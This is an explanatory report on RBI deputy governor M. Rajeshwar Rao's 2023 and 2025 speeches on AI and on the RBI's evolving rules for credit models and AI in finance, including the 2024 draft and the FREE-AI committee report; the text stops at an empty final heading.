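# M. Rajeshwar Rao's remarks on AI and the Reserve Bank of India's approach to regulating it

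## The Reserve Bank's fintech work and Rao's 2023 speech on AI

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is India's central bank and regulates and supervises the country's banks and many of its other lenders. These firms rely on models, which turn data and assumptions into outputs for making decisions, such as credit scores. As lenders began to build models with artificial intelligence, the RBI had to decide what to ask of them. M. Rajeshwar Rao, a deputy governor from 2020 to 2025, gave speeches on the question in December 2023 and September 2025. Between the two speeches, the RBI published draft rules on credit models, and a committee it had appointed reported in August 2025. Guidance on all models followed on 3 December 2026. Neither the speeches nor the committee's advice binds lenders. The RBI creates legal obligations by issuing instructions under its statutes.

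Rao was a career central banker who joined the RBI in 1984. His earlier posts included banking ombudsman in New Delhi, head of the Risk Monitoring Department and executive director, according to the RBI's *Deputy Governor* page. He became deputy governor on 9 October 2020 for three years, and the government extended his term twice by a year. His successor took over on 9 October 2025, according to the RBI's *Deputy Governor Shri Shirish Chandra Murmu* (2025). Rao's departments changed over those five years but always included Regulation and Enforcement. He also had monetary policy for some months in 2025, until it passed to a new colleague, Poonam Gupta, according to The Week's *RBI shuffles portfolios of dy guvs* (2025). At the time of his first AI speech he also oversaw Communication, Legal and Risk Monitoring, while another deputy governor, T Rabi Sankar, oversaw the Fintech Department,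 according to the RBI's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2023). Rao therefore spoke about AI as the official in charge of regulation, not of the innovation programmes.

### The RBI's mandate and its sandbox

The RBI calls a firm under its authority a "regulated entity". The term covers commercial banks, co-operative banks and non-bank lenders (which Indian law calls non-banking financial companies), but not everyone who lends. In its *Recommendations of the Working group on Digital Lending* (2022), the RBI sorted digital lenders into those it regulates, those that operate under some other law, and those that no law covers. It applied its framework only to the first group and their agents.

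In the same document, the RBI traced its task to the preamble of the Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934, under which it must operate the country's credit system "to its advantage". The bank reads this as a duty to encourage new products and ways of delivering credit while preserving stability and protecting depositors and customers. In *Innovations in Banking*, the published text of his first AI speech, Rao (2024) called the RBI "one of the very few central banks" with a developmental mandate alongside the traditional functions. His main example was UPI, India's instant payment system, which carried about 83 billion transactions worth some ₹140 trillion in the financial year 2022–23, roughly 43% of retail payments by value. The developmental and protective parts of the mandate can conflict. For example, a scoring model that reaches people with no credit history widens access to loans but may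 also misjudge them on limited evidence.

The RBI first responded to that problem with a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test new products on a limited scale under the regulator's supervision. An inter-regulatory working group that the RBI set up in July 2016 recommended one in a February 2018 report, and the RBI published the rules on 13 August 2019 as its *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox*. Banks, statutory financial institutions and companies incorporated in India could apply. An applicant needed a net worth of at least 25 lakh rupees (2.5 million), fit and proper directors, and a product technically ready for the wider market. It also had to show a gap that the product would fill or a regulatory barrier that stood in its way. The original framework listed artificial intelligence and machine learning among the suitable technologies, and cryptocurrency services and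 credit registries among the products and services the RBI might refuse.

A test ran in five stages. The RBI's fintech unit allowed four weeks to screen applications, four to design the test with the applicant, three to assess the design and propose any relaxation of the rules, up to twelve for the test itself, and four to evaluate the outcome. During the test, the RBI could relax requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience or track record. It would not relax those on customer privacy, the security of payments and payment data, or checks against money laundering, and it could not waive the law. The RBI also expected limits to contain any failure, such as a cap on the number of customers or on their losses. Firms remained liable throughout and had to warn test customers of the risks, obtain their explicit consent, let them withdraw and carry insurance against claims.

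The RBI ran the sandbox in cohorts, each with a theme. The table combines the summary in the RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* notice of 9 April 2025 with the outcome of the fifth cohort, which the bank announced in its *Regulatory Sandbox* notice of 14 August 2025.

| Theme | Applications | Shortlisted for testing | Successful exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
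| Lending to small businesses | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Preventing financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Any theme | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Later applications on closed themes (to April 2025) | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Across the five cohorts, 112 applications led to 33 places and 19 successful products. The early products had little to do with AI. All six in the first cohort were ways to pay offline, by voice or from a basic phone. The lending cohort added automated credit assessment based on invoices and cash flows. Products that firms openly described as AI appeared in the fraud cohort, which the RBI set out in *Regulatory Sandbox (RS)* (2023). HSBC and the payments company Wibmo proposed a machine-learning tool to catch card fraud by pooling signals across banks. Trusting Social, a credit-scoring firm, proposed to predict people's home and office addresses from phone usage and location signals, and to rank phone subscribers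 by their risk of default.

Of those, only Trusting Social's default ranking passed. In June 2024, two years after the cohort opened, the RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) notice listed it as viable "within the boundary conditions defined during testing" and noted its use for people new to credit. Regulated entities could consider adopting it if they complied with the ordinary rules. The notice gives no error rates and does not compare results between groups of borrowers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the test looked for bias. This gap matters because location data is one of the two sources of hidden discrimination that Rao had identified six months earlier.

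The RBI also set up the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, in Rao's words, "to accelerate innovation across the spectrum of financial services". Rao cited both the hub and the sandbox as evidence of the bank's commitment to technology-led innovation. Neither makes rules, so a lender that wanted to put a machine-learning model into everyday use still had to look to the RBI's general instructions. In 2023, the most relevant of these were the rules on digital lending.

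### The digital lending rules of 2022

These rules grew out of complaints about loan apps. The RBI set up a working group in January 2021, and its August 2022 response to the group's report cited third parties operating without restraint, mis-selling, breaches of privacy, exorbitant interest and unethical debt collection. The binding text followed on 2 September 2022 as the RBI's *Guidelines on Digital Lending* (2022), a circular whose Department of Regulation reference number shows that it came from Rao's side of the bank. It defined digital lending as a "remote and automated lending process", from finding the customer to recovering the debt.

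Although its subject was defined partly by automation, the circular contained little on how a machine should decide, and no clause on algorithms. The closest provision was a duty to record a borrower's economic profile, such as age, occupation and income, so as to assess creditworthiness "in an auditable way". An auditor had to be able to retrace the assessment, but the RBI did not require that the method be fair or accurate, or that the borrower be able to learn the reasons. Another clause barred lenders from raising a credit limit automatically without the borrower's explicit consent.

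The circular did much more to restrict the data that could reach a model. Lending apps could collect only the data they needed, with prior consent and an audit trail, and could not access a phone's files, contact list or call logs. Borrowers could refuse the use of particular data, withdraw consent or have the app delete their data. The lender also remained responsible for the conduct of any outside firm that found customers or supported credit decisions on its behalf. The data limits matter for AI because a learning system can draw unexpected inferences from data such as a contact list, and the lender's responsibility matters because many lenders get their technology from other firms. The RBI replaced the circular with new directions on 8 May 2025.

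### The speech of 22 December 2023

Rao spoke by remote link to the Indian Economic Association's annual conference in Delhi, and the RBI published his text on 1 January 2024. Much of the speech covers the history of Indian banking and the RBI's technology projects. Rao called himself "no expert on technology" and limited his remarks on AI to what it meant for the economy and finance.

Rao began by contrasting traditional AI with generative AI. He said traditional AI performs a particular task or set of tasks, finding patterns in data and making predictions within boundaries that someone has fixed beforehand. Generative AI produces content such as text, images and audio, and he reported that people credit it with general intelligence comparable to a human's and an ability to adapt across many domains. The contrast is serviceable for an audience of economists, but it blurs a point that matters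 for lending. Rao described traditional AI as following "specific pre-set rules", yet a few minutes later he said that AI models, unlike older financial models with fixed parameters, learn the rules for themselves and alter their own settings as they go. A credit-scoring system that learns from past loans is traditional AI by his definition, since it does one job, but it also learns its own rules, which is the trait that worried him, so the dangers he went on to describe can arise without generative AI.

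Rao called estimates of AI's economic gains "substantial but highly uncertain". He cited research, most of which found that labour productivity growth at early-adopting firms rose by around two to three percentage points a year, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could lift global GDP by about 7% over ten years. He said financial firms around the world had so far used AI mostly for back-office work and efficiency. Some used it for routine compliance or to detect money laundering, and some had begun to use it in lending decisions and to identify target customers.

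Rao grouped his concerns under three headings, the first being data bias and robustness. A model inherits the errors and prejudices in its training data. People are biased too, he conceded, but institutions have built checks around human decisions over time. A model that rewrites its own parameters can become a "black box" that auditors and supervisors struggle to interpret. He also listed technical weaknesses, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to skew the results, and data drift, in which conditions change and no longer match the training data. For example, a model trained on data from years of easy credit may misjudge borrowers in a recession, even if its code has no faults.

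On governance, Rao worried that firms would let systems act alone, reducing or removing human judgement. He also raised hazards specific to generative systems: prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads; hallucination, where the model produces false statements with no basis in its data; and toxic output. He thought regulators and managers might need to review their frameworks for consumer protection, cybersecurity and privacy, and that institutions would need structures to oversee a system throughout its life, from acquiring the data to evaluating the system in use, with regular audits.

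Under his third heading, transparency, Rao said that an algorithm may predict a person's gender from their shopping history, or their ethnicity from location data. Suppose a lender deletes gender from its records before building a credit model, but leaves in what applicants buy. In those records, 80% of the women and 10% of the men buy a certain product, and the lender's staff were harder on women in the past. A model that learns to imitate the staff's decisions will find that buyers of the product tended to be refused. If it refuses all such buyers, it turns away 80% of women and 10% of men, even though it was never given anyone's gender. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the mechanism Rao described. Deleting the gender field also makes the problem harder to see, because the lender can no longer compare how men and women fare. Rao added that a self-learning model may become discriminatory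 after some time, so a test that finds no bias at launch doesn't show that the model will remain fair.

### The ten aspects

Rao then outlined ten aspects that institutions "may consider" when they design AI systems. Some of his wording was firmer. Institutions "shall" be able to explain their decisions and "must" test rigorously, and he had introduced this part of the speech as a statement of "our expectations". The list was still not binding, with no statutory basis, deadline, reporting duty or penalty. The digital lending circular, by contrast, had cited sections of five Acts and given lenders until 30 November 2022 to bring existing loans into line. A lender that disregarded the ten aspects in 2024 would have broken no rule by doing so, though lenders had good reason to listen to suggestions from the official who oversaw regulation. The RBI's first draft rules on credit models came eight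 months after the speech.

Fairness is first on Rao's list of ten. He said an algorithm should not discriminate on grounds that the law prohibits or that people otherwise consider unethical, and he suggested regular audits of both the algorithm and its outcomes, external validation, and techniques to find and correct bias. In the shopping example, comparing approval rates would reveal a gap that inspecting the inputs would miss. He did not say how large a gap is too large, or what a lender should do if a purchase that mostly women make does predict repayment. Data privacy, also on the list, complicates the audit. Rao asked institutions to design models that comply with data protection rules and to handle personal information securely. But a lender cannot compare men with women unless it knows or estimates each applicant's gender, and he left institutions to reconcile the two requirements.

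For accuracy, he wanted suitable training data, an understanding of the kinds of error a model makes, and steady work to reduce false positives and false negatives. In a model that flags likely defaulters, a false positive is a sound borrower whom the lender turns away, and a false negative is a bad loan. For a given model, a stricter cut-off produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and the borrower and the bank may disagree. Consistency meant applying the algorithm the same way across situations and not changing its parameters too often "to suit specific interests". A lender that loosened its cut-off at the end of each quarter to meet a sales target would be inconsistent in this sense.

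For robustness, Rao asked for rigorous validation and testing under different conditions, training data that covers a broad range of them, and a model whose output does not change sharply when its inputs change slightly. A bank might rerun its model on loans from a downturn, or alter an applicant's income by a trivial amount and see whether the score jumps. For monitoring and updating, he asked for regular performance checks after launch, and for checks that self-learning systems still do what their designers intended. His call for updates is in slight tension with his warning, under consistency, against frequent changes. The sensible reading is that a lender should change a model when evidence justifies it and be able to show that evidence, though Rao did not say this.

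Accountability requires a lender to make clear who answers for a model's performance, robustness and fairness, under a framework of audits, internal reviews and external assessments. In practice, the lender must name a person who cannot blame the software. Human oversight means that people can review, override or stop a model's decisions. Rao wanted it for "complex or ambiguous cases" and for ethical considerations, so a bank might send borderline applications to a loan officer. But a model can be wrong even when it assigns high confidence to a decision. The refused women in the example above would not look borderline, so no officer would see their files unless the bank also sampled the clear refusals.

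The remaining two, transparency and explainability, overlap, and Rao left them the vaguest. Transparency means that everyone concerned should know what goes into a decision and how the system reaches it, and that both regulators and consumers should be able to understand the process. Explainability is how far people can state the main factors behind a model's result in terms that others understand. Rao asked that institutions be able to explain those factors clearly, understand their own systems, and open channels for customers' queries and disputes. For a refused applicant, this would mean getting reasons and having somewhere to contest them.

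Rao did not say how much explanation is enough. A lender could tell an applicant that her income was too low for the loan, give her a ranked list of the factors that counted against her, or show a supervisor how each input moved the score. These explanations differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal. Rao did not say whether a customer and a supervisor are owed the same explanation, or what follows if a model is too opaque to explain. He had just described AI models as "inherently complex and opaque", so a strict reading of his list might rule out some of the most accurate ones. On a loose reading, a lender could comply with a stock sentence. He offered a partial guide in closing, saying that human supervision should be "commensurate with the risks" and that strong governance matters most in high-value decisions, but he did not apply that scale to each of the ten aspects.

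Rao also raised two concerns that went beyond individual institutions. He said access to AI would be uneven among countries, and that advanced economies might gain more than emerging ones, where a larger share of people work in farming and construction and there is less for AI to do. He based this argument only on the make-up of employment and presented it as a possibility. He also said that only a handful of entities in the world hold enough data to train generative models, which raises questions of competition and jurisdiction. He proposed no remedy beyond more international cooperation. This concentration affects Indian lenders more directly than he acknowledged, because a bank that cannot train such a model must get one from a company that can, and that company may be outside the RBI's reach. The 2022 lending rules had already made lenders answerable for their agents, but none of the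 ten aspects covered models that a regulated entity gets from an outside supplier, or what a bank should do when the supplier will not explain how its model works.

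## The 2024 draft rules on credit models

On 5 August 2024, the RBI released a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024). It covered suppliers' models, which Rao's ten aspects left out. In a press release the same day, the RBI (2024) asked for comments by 4 September, addressed to the Credit Risk Group in the Department of Regulation, one of Rao's departments. The RBI never finalised the draft, so lenders never had to follow it. It is still the fullest record of what the RBI was ready to demand of them within a year of his speech.

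The draft rules dealt with model risk, the risk of harm or loss because a model is wrong, misused or out of date. In its covering letter, the RBI explained that models rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and that newer technology had made credit decisions faster but the risks harder to manage. The RBI had also recently warned non-bank lenders against relying too heavily on algorithm-based credit models, according to *Reserve Bank of India lays down regulatory principles for credit risk models* (2024), a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

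### Scope, legal force and deadlines

The draft would have repealed one chapter of the RBI's *Guidance Note on Credit Risk Management* (2002). That chapter is mostly a survey of techniques, from regression to neural networks. It describes neural networks as systems that arrive at a decision model by trial and error. Banks "may adopt any model" that suits their size, complexity and appetite for risk, as long as it can, for example, tell safer loans from riskier ones and identify problem loans early. The chapter does not require banks to validate their models. It applied only to commercial banks, not to regional rural banks or local area banks.

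The 2024 draft covered many more kinds of lender than the RBI had covered in 2002. The RBI addressed it to all commercial banks, including the two kinds it had left out in 2002, as well as urban, state and central co-operative banks, all non-bank lenders, housing finance companies and the All-India Financial Institutions, which are national development lenders. The draft set no minimum size, so a small co-operative bank would have had the same list of duties as the largest commercial bank.

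The RBI cited its powers under the Banking Regulation Act of 1949, the Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 and the National Housing Bank Act of 1987. Most of the draft's clauses used "shall", whereas Rao had offered points that institutions "may consider". A few clauses used weaker wording. For example, a model "should" be able to adapt to changing business conditions, and lenders "may" hire outside experts to validate their models.

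The circular was to take effect within three months of its issue, and new models would have to comply from then on. Lenders would have had six months from issue to validate the models they already used, so a bank with 100 credit models in use would have needed to validate about four a week.

### What a lender would have to do

The RBI defined a credit risk model as "any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical principles and assumptions" to turn data into an output for credit decisions. Those decisions included choosing and scoring borrowers, pricing loans, analysing the risk of different kinds of loan, and estimating loss provisions and capital. The definition covers spreadsheet formulas that set interest rates as well as neural networks. A formula counts even if a person makes the final decision, because its output informs that decision.

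Each lender's board would have to approve a detailed policy covering every model from development or purchase onwards. The policy would have to set out who oversees and validates models, what records the lender keeps, how it controls changes and deals with suppliers, and what internal audit does. Oversight could vary with a model's "materiality", meaning how much depends on it, though the RBI gave no scale for measuring this. The lender would also have to keep an inventory of approved models, whether it had built or bought them. Without one, it could easily forget that it uses a model, such as a formula in one department's spreadsheet, and so fail to validate it.

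The board's risk management committee, or another sub-committee chosen by the board, would have to approve the use of each model and any later change in its inputs or assumptions. The RBI made no exception for minor models or small changes. This is workable for a scorecard that staff revise once a year, but much less so for a model that retrains itself every week on new loans. The draft left unclear whether such retraining changes a model's "inputs or assumptions". If it does, the committee would have to approve a new version every week; otherwise, the model could change substantially before anyone had to review it again.

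Seven principles covered how a lender builds or chooses a model. The lender had to define the problem the model was meant to solve, use robust inputs and assumptions, and document how sensitive the outputs were to them. The model had to be adaptable and connect to the lender's core banking and risk systems. If staff overrode its results on subjective grounds, they had to follow the policy and leave a record an auditor could check. The model's outcomes also had to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable".

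The RBI defined none of those four words. To a statistician, an unbiased model is one whose predictions are right on average, while in ordinary speech it is one that treats people fairly. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female borrowers, 6% of the men and 2% of the women default, and the model predicts a 4% default rate for everyone. The prediction is right on average, but for women it is double their actual rate. Another clause told validators to look for "instances of bias or discrimination", so the RBI must have had fairness at least partly in mind, but a lender whose model was unbiased only in the statistical sense could still have claimed to meet the requirement.

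The draft was a little clearer about explanation. It required the documents for each model to give users and top management at the lender, as well as supervisors, a clear understanding of the model. Rao had left open whether customers and supervisors are owed the same explanation, and the draft did not require lenders to give customers any.

### Validation and the RBI's right to look

Lenders would have to validate each model before using it, after any amendment that followed a material event, and at least once a year. In validation, people independent of those who built or chose the model check that it works and suits its purpose. They would have to examine its assumptions, the accuracy and sources of its data, its compliance with law and regulation, and its documentation. They would also have to review its weaknesses, including any bias, and back-test it by comparing its predictions with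 what later happened.

The validators had to report their results in plain measures chosen beforehand, which stops a lender from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results. They also had to compare the results with benchmarks in the lender's own policy, so a lender with lax benchmarks could pass easily unless the RBI objected. The results then went to the board's risk committee.

Under the draft, the RBI could examine any credit model in use and bring in outside experts to validate it. For a third-party model, the lender's contract with the supplier had to permit this examination and give the lender enough technical documentation for a "reasonable understanding" of the model's design, configuration and operation. The RBI addressed the draft only to regulated entities, so it relied on these contracts to reach their software suppliers.

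### An invented example: a bought-in score that is too optimistic

Suppose a non-bank lender buys a machine-learning credit score from a software company. The score predicts that 4% of accepted borrowers will default within a year. The lender makes 10,000 loans, and 6% default.

The lender's credit team chooses the score under the board-approved policy. Whoever negotiates the contract must secure the technical documents and the RBI's right of access. Colleagues who had no part in the choice then validate the score on the lender's old loans, and it predicts the outcomes of those loans well. But they learn from the documents that the supplier trained it mostly on salaried people in large cities, while the lender plans to expand among small-town shopkeepers. They report this as a limitation, and the board's risk committee reads the report but still approves the score. Under the lender's policy,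 a gap of more than one percentage point between predicted and actual defaults requires action.

A year later, the validators back-test the score and find that 600 of the 10,000 loans defaulted, where the score had predicted 400. They first check whether this could be bad luck. If each borrower independently had a 4% chance of default, the standard deviation of the number of defaults would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The actual figure is ten standard deviations above the forecast, so chance is not a credible explanation. (With 100 loans, six defaults instead of four would be only about one standard deviation above, which is a difficulty for a small lender with few loans to test on.) Defaults are not truly independent, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so the validators also split the loans by score to find out whether the model or the economy caused the gap.

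| Risk band given by the score | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 60 (1.2%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 150 (5%) |
| High | 2,000 | 230 (11.5%) | 390 (19.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |

The score still ranks the bands in the right order. The high-risk band accounts for 160 of the 200 extra defaults, and the validators find that most of the shopkeepers are in it. A general downturn would probably have caused more defaults in the other bands. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates and loss provisions, both were too low for that group.

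The validators must take these results to the risk committee, which can stop using the score for shopkeepers, ask the supplier to recalibrate it, or withdraw it. A recalibrated score would need a new validation and the committee's approval before the lender used it.

The RBI's supervisors may then ask why the committee approved the score despite the warning and how quickly it acted once the defaults rose. They may also have their own experts test the score. The lender can't defend itself by blaming the software company, because the draft made lenders "ultimately responsible and accountable" for the outcomes of the models they buy. It might recover some money from the software company under their contract, but it would still be accountable to the RBI.

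Even a careful back-test of this kind covers only people who received loans. The lender has no repayment records for any sound borrowers the score turned away, so the table omits the false positives that Rao wanted lenders to reduce. A lender could look for them by approving a small random sample of the applicants the score would refuse, though the RBI did not ask for this.

### Machine learning without the name

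The draft never mentions AI or machine learning. The RBI can hardly have overlooked them, since it had listed neural networks in 2002 and Rao had just given a speech on AI. A machine-learning credit score falls under the draft because it is a statistical method whose output a lender uses for credit decisions. This broad definition is useful because a lender could not avoid validation by arguing that its software isn't AI, and the RBI would not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. Covering simpler models also makes sense for fairness, since a scorecard can discriminate just as a neural network can.

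The drawback was that the RBI set no specific safeguards against the ways learning systems go wrong. Rao had warned of models that change after launch and of attackers who tamper with training data, but the draft had no clause on either and imposed only general duties to monitor and validate models. Lenders had to record when staff overrode a model, but they did not have to ensure that someone could stop one.

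The draft mostly did not cover generative AI. A chatbot that gives borrowers false information about their loans makes no credit decision, so it would have fallen outside the rules. A language model that summarises applications for a loan officer is a harder case, because its output is text but the officer may rely on it to approve or refuse a loan. The draft also contained little on the treatment of customers. Lenders did not have to tell applicants that a model had assessed them, give reasons for a refusal or offer a way to contest it.

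The RBI filled some of these gaps in June 2026 with a wider draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, which has clauses on false output from generative models and on telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system. In a note on the draft, *RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026*, Vinod Kothari Consultants said it was the first to give dedicated regulatory attention to AI models in credit underwriting.

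### Reactions and the fate of the draft

Parikh and Varma welcomed the 2024 draft in a Business Standard column, *RBI's new credit risk standards are game changer for Indian economy*. They argued that Indian lenders lacked a formal way of managing model risk, and that a lender that managed it well would assess credit more precisely and gain its customers' trust.

FinBox, a lending-software company, objected to the cost of complying with the June 2026 draft in *The RBI wants third-party models on your books*. The objection also applies to the 2024 draft, which required independent validation too. FinBox argued that the burden falls hardest on lean lenders that outsource most of their technology, and that these often serve people with little credit history, who would lose out if the lenders pulled back. FinBox has a commercial interest in outsourcing, though it accepted that explainability,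 human oversight and board accountability are good for borrowers. All About Fintech's newsletter *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance* notes that the 2026 draft would require independent validation at every regulated entity. But in a small co-operative bank, the only person who understands a model may be the one who chose it. The 2024 draft let such a bank hire an outside validator, but it would have to pay for one every year.

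Suppliers may also treat a model's design as a trade secret, and a small lender has little power to make them disclose it. In its 2024 draft, the RBI asked only for "minimum technical documentation", which a supplier could accept more easily but which might not be enough for validators. Without access to the design, validators can back-test a model by comparing its scores with later defaults, but they cannot carry out the review of its assumptions that the draft also required.

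The RBI later relaxed its position somewhat. When a supplier disclosed too little about an AI model, the June 2026 draft let a lender manage the risk by limiting its use of the model, according to the industry body DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance of 3 December 2026 calls for the risk committee's approval only for high-risk models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. But the RBI still expects lenders to arrange their own validation, even if the supplier has certified the model.

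Rao said in September 2025 that the RBI would widen the 2024 draft. The next month, the RBI included broad principles on model risk in separate draft rules on loan-loss provisions, according to Rediff's *RBI Proposes Credit Risk Norm Changes for Banks*. The RBI (2026) still called the 2024 text a draft in its notice of 24 June 2026. The 2024 circular would have repealed the old chapter on credit models, but EconoTimes reported that the December 2026 guidance superseded that chapter, so the chapter must still have been in force and the circular still a draft. For more than two years after the RBI proposed yearly validation, its guidance note still allowed commercial banks to adopt any model that suited them.

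## The 2025 committee report on AI and Rao's speech a month later

Four months after releasing its draft rules on credit models, the RBI asked a committee made up mostly of outsiders for advice on AI across finance. It announced the committee on 6 December 2024, appointed it on 26 December and published its advisory report on 13 August 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). In its yearly review of banking, the RBI explained that it wanted to address risks such as algorithmic bias and unexplained decisions "early in the adoption cycle". The committee became known as the FREE-AI committee, after the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI it had to propose.

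### The committee and its surveys

Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay, chaired the committee, according to the full report on the Reserve Bank of India's website. The other members were Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI school at IIT Madras; Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog; Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the IT ministry; Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal; Anjani Rathor of HDFC Bank; Sree Hari Nagaralu of Microsoft India; and Suvendu Pati of the RBI's FinTech Department. The committee and its staff consulted dozens of banks, lenders and technology companies, but their published lists of those consulted include no consumer organisation.

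Rao was not a member of the committee, and the report does not name him. The committee thanked another deputy governor, T Rabi Sankar, for his "vision", and FinTech Department staff helped draft the report. The only visible link to Rao is a meeting on 5 February 2025 with officials from his Department of Regulation. The report therefore came from the innovation side of the RBI, with some input from its regulatory side.

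The committee drew on two RBI surveys. Between February and May 2025, the Department of Supervision gave a short questionnaire to 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions, which held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 (20.8%) were using or developing even one AI system. The FinTech Department surveyed 76 entities in more depth, then interviewed technology chiefs at 55 of them. It found that 67% were exploring generative AI, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots.

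The 20.8% is a share of institutions, not of customers or money. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks reported using AI, compared with fewer than 10% of the mid-sized and larger ones surveyed and 27% of the 171 non-bank lenders. Large banks used more, so a typical bank customer was probably more likely to encounter an AI system than the 20.8% suggests. The surveys also used a broad definition of AI. Most respondents relied largely on simple rule-based systems that do not learn, or on moderately complex machine learning.

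Safeguards were uncommon even among the 127. About 37% retrained their models periodically, but only 21% monitored for drift in the data or the model. About 35% tested for bias, but only during development, so they would miss a model that became discriminatory after launch, which Rao had warned in 2023 could happen. Only 18%, or about 23 institutions, kept audit logs. Some of the 127 were still building their systems and may have had nothing to log, but the RBI's rules already required digital lenders to assess borrowers in an auditable way.

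### The seven principles

The committee called its principles "sutras", from the Sanskrit for thread.

| Principle | What the committee meant by it |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | AI should strengthen public trust in finance |
| People First | People keep final authority and know when they are dealing with AI |
| Innovation over Restraint | Institutions should pursue innovation that serves society |
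| Fairness and Equity | AI should not discriminate, and should widen access to finance |
| Accountability | Whoever deploys a system answers for it, however automated it is |
| Understandable by Design | Institutions should understand what their systems produce |
| Safety, Resilience, and Sustainability | Systems should withstand faults and attacks and use energy sparingly |

The committee grouped its 26 recommendations under six pillars. Thirteen of them, under infrastructure, policy and capacity, cover ways to promote AI. The other 13, under governance, protection and assurance, cover ways to contain its risks.

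### Help for small lenders and lighter rules for small loans

Large banks hold huge datasets that small lenders lack, so the committee proposed a shared, publicly governed store of financial data in standard formats. Regulators, industry and academics would run it jointly, using anonymisation and other techniques to protect personal information. The committee also wanted an AI sandbox that would give firms computing power, data and ready-made models to build and test products before launch. Unlike the RBI's existing sandbox, it would not relax any rules. To pay for shared data and computing, the committee suggested that the RBI consider setting aside ₹5,000 crore (50 billion rupees), plus ₹1,000 crore a year for five years.

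The committee also made a less expensive proposal that could matter more to borrowers. It argued that the burden of validating models discourages lenders from using AI to make small loans, for example under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees), to people new to formal credit. It recommended lowering compliance expectations for such lending "as far as is possible" while keeping basic safeguards. Lenders have the least data on these borrowers, so a model's predictions about them are hardest to trust without validation. A bad loan of ₹50,000 can do lasting damage to a poor household, even if it hardly affects the bank. The committee asked for protection against predatory lending and for explanations good enough to rule out discrimination, but it did not specify which checks a lender could drop.

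### Policies, audits and customers' rights

Each regulated entity would adopt a board-approved AI policy that sorts its uses of AI by risk. In the committee's suggested scheme, summarising documents is low-risk, a customer chatbot is medium-risk and deciding on loans is high-risk. The last rating is inconsistent with another passage in the report, where the committee explained the early popularity of AI in customer support, marketing, cybersecurity and credit underwriting by saying that these functions "typically involved lower risks". Underwriting made up 13.7% of the 583 applications that institutions reported, or about 80 systems. A lender that relied on that passage could give them too little scrutiny.

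Audits would depend on a system's risk class. Auditors would check the system's input data, the model itself and its decisions, and high-risk or complex uses would also need an independent outside audit. To catch errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, the committee also proposed that staff periodically review a sample of decisions, perhaps 1%, or 2,000 files a year at a lender that decides 200,000 applications. A random sample would include applications the model rejected with high confidence, which a review of only borderline cases would miss.

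The committee said institutions must tell customers when they are dealing with AI, let them switch to a person and give them a way to challenge AI decisions. These protections went further than any in the 2024 draft. But the committee's principle on understandable systems requires only that the institution understand the outcomes, and the committee did not say what reasons a refused applicant should receive.

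### Liability and incident reports

The committee separated compensation from punishment. An institution would remain liable for any loss its AI caused a customer. But supervisors would give it a chance to fix a first failure before taking full action if it had followed safeguards such as audits, incident reporting and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This leniency would not apply to repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to repair a known fault.

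If a bank's fraud detector wrongly froze 2,000 accounts over a weekend and some customers incurred late fees on their bills, the bank would repay the fees. It could expect to avoid a penalty if it had tested the system properly, reported the failure and corrected it. The proposal suits a sudden fault like this better than a slow one. It is unclear from the committee's text whether a credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of women over a year has failed once or thousands of times. Compensation is also harder to arrange in that case, because a refused applicant may never learn of the error and would struggle to estimate the loss.

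The committee took the same approach to reporting. Institutions would tell regulators what a system should have done, what it did instead and how they found out. They would not be penalised for reporting alone if they disclosed everything and acted in time. The reasoning is sound, since a lender that expects a fine for every reported fault will report fewer faults. Leniency weakens deterrence, but the committee limited that effect by attaching these conditions.

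### Rao's nine uses of AI in lending

Rao (2025) gave the speech *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* at a banking summit in Mumbai on 16 September 2025, three weeks before he left office. He began by saying that only around 25% of Indian adults had access to formal loans. The first of his nine uses for AI was therefore to assess "credit invisibles", people with no formal credit history. A lender would study their digital records and lend against cash flow instead of property. He cited the government's Grameen Credit Score, a rural scoring scheme that draws on instant payments, subsidy receipts and utility bills.

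For example, a tea-stall owner with no loan history might receive ₹40,000 a month through UPI and pay ₹25,000 for supplies and rent. The remaining ₹15,000 gives a lender some basis for setting an affordable instalment. A model could also learn which patterns of income tend to precede default. But a stall that takes mostly cash would look poorer than it is, and lenders would still know little about the people with the fewest digital records. Using a wider range of data also gives a model more ways to infer gender or ethnicity, the danger Rao had described in 2023.

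Three more uses concern the decision to lend: processing loans faster, especially working capital loans for small businesses; analysing transactions more closely; and tailoring loans to what a borrower can afford. After a loan is made, AI could give early warning of default, design repayment plans and decide which borrowers to contact first. The remaining uses are reading documents and spotting forgeries, answering customers in their own languages and sorting their complaints, and detecting fraud and cyberattacks.

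### Suppliers and models that fail together

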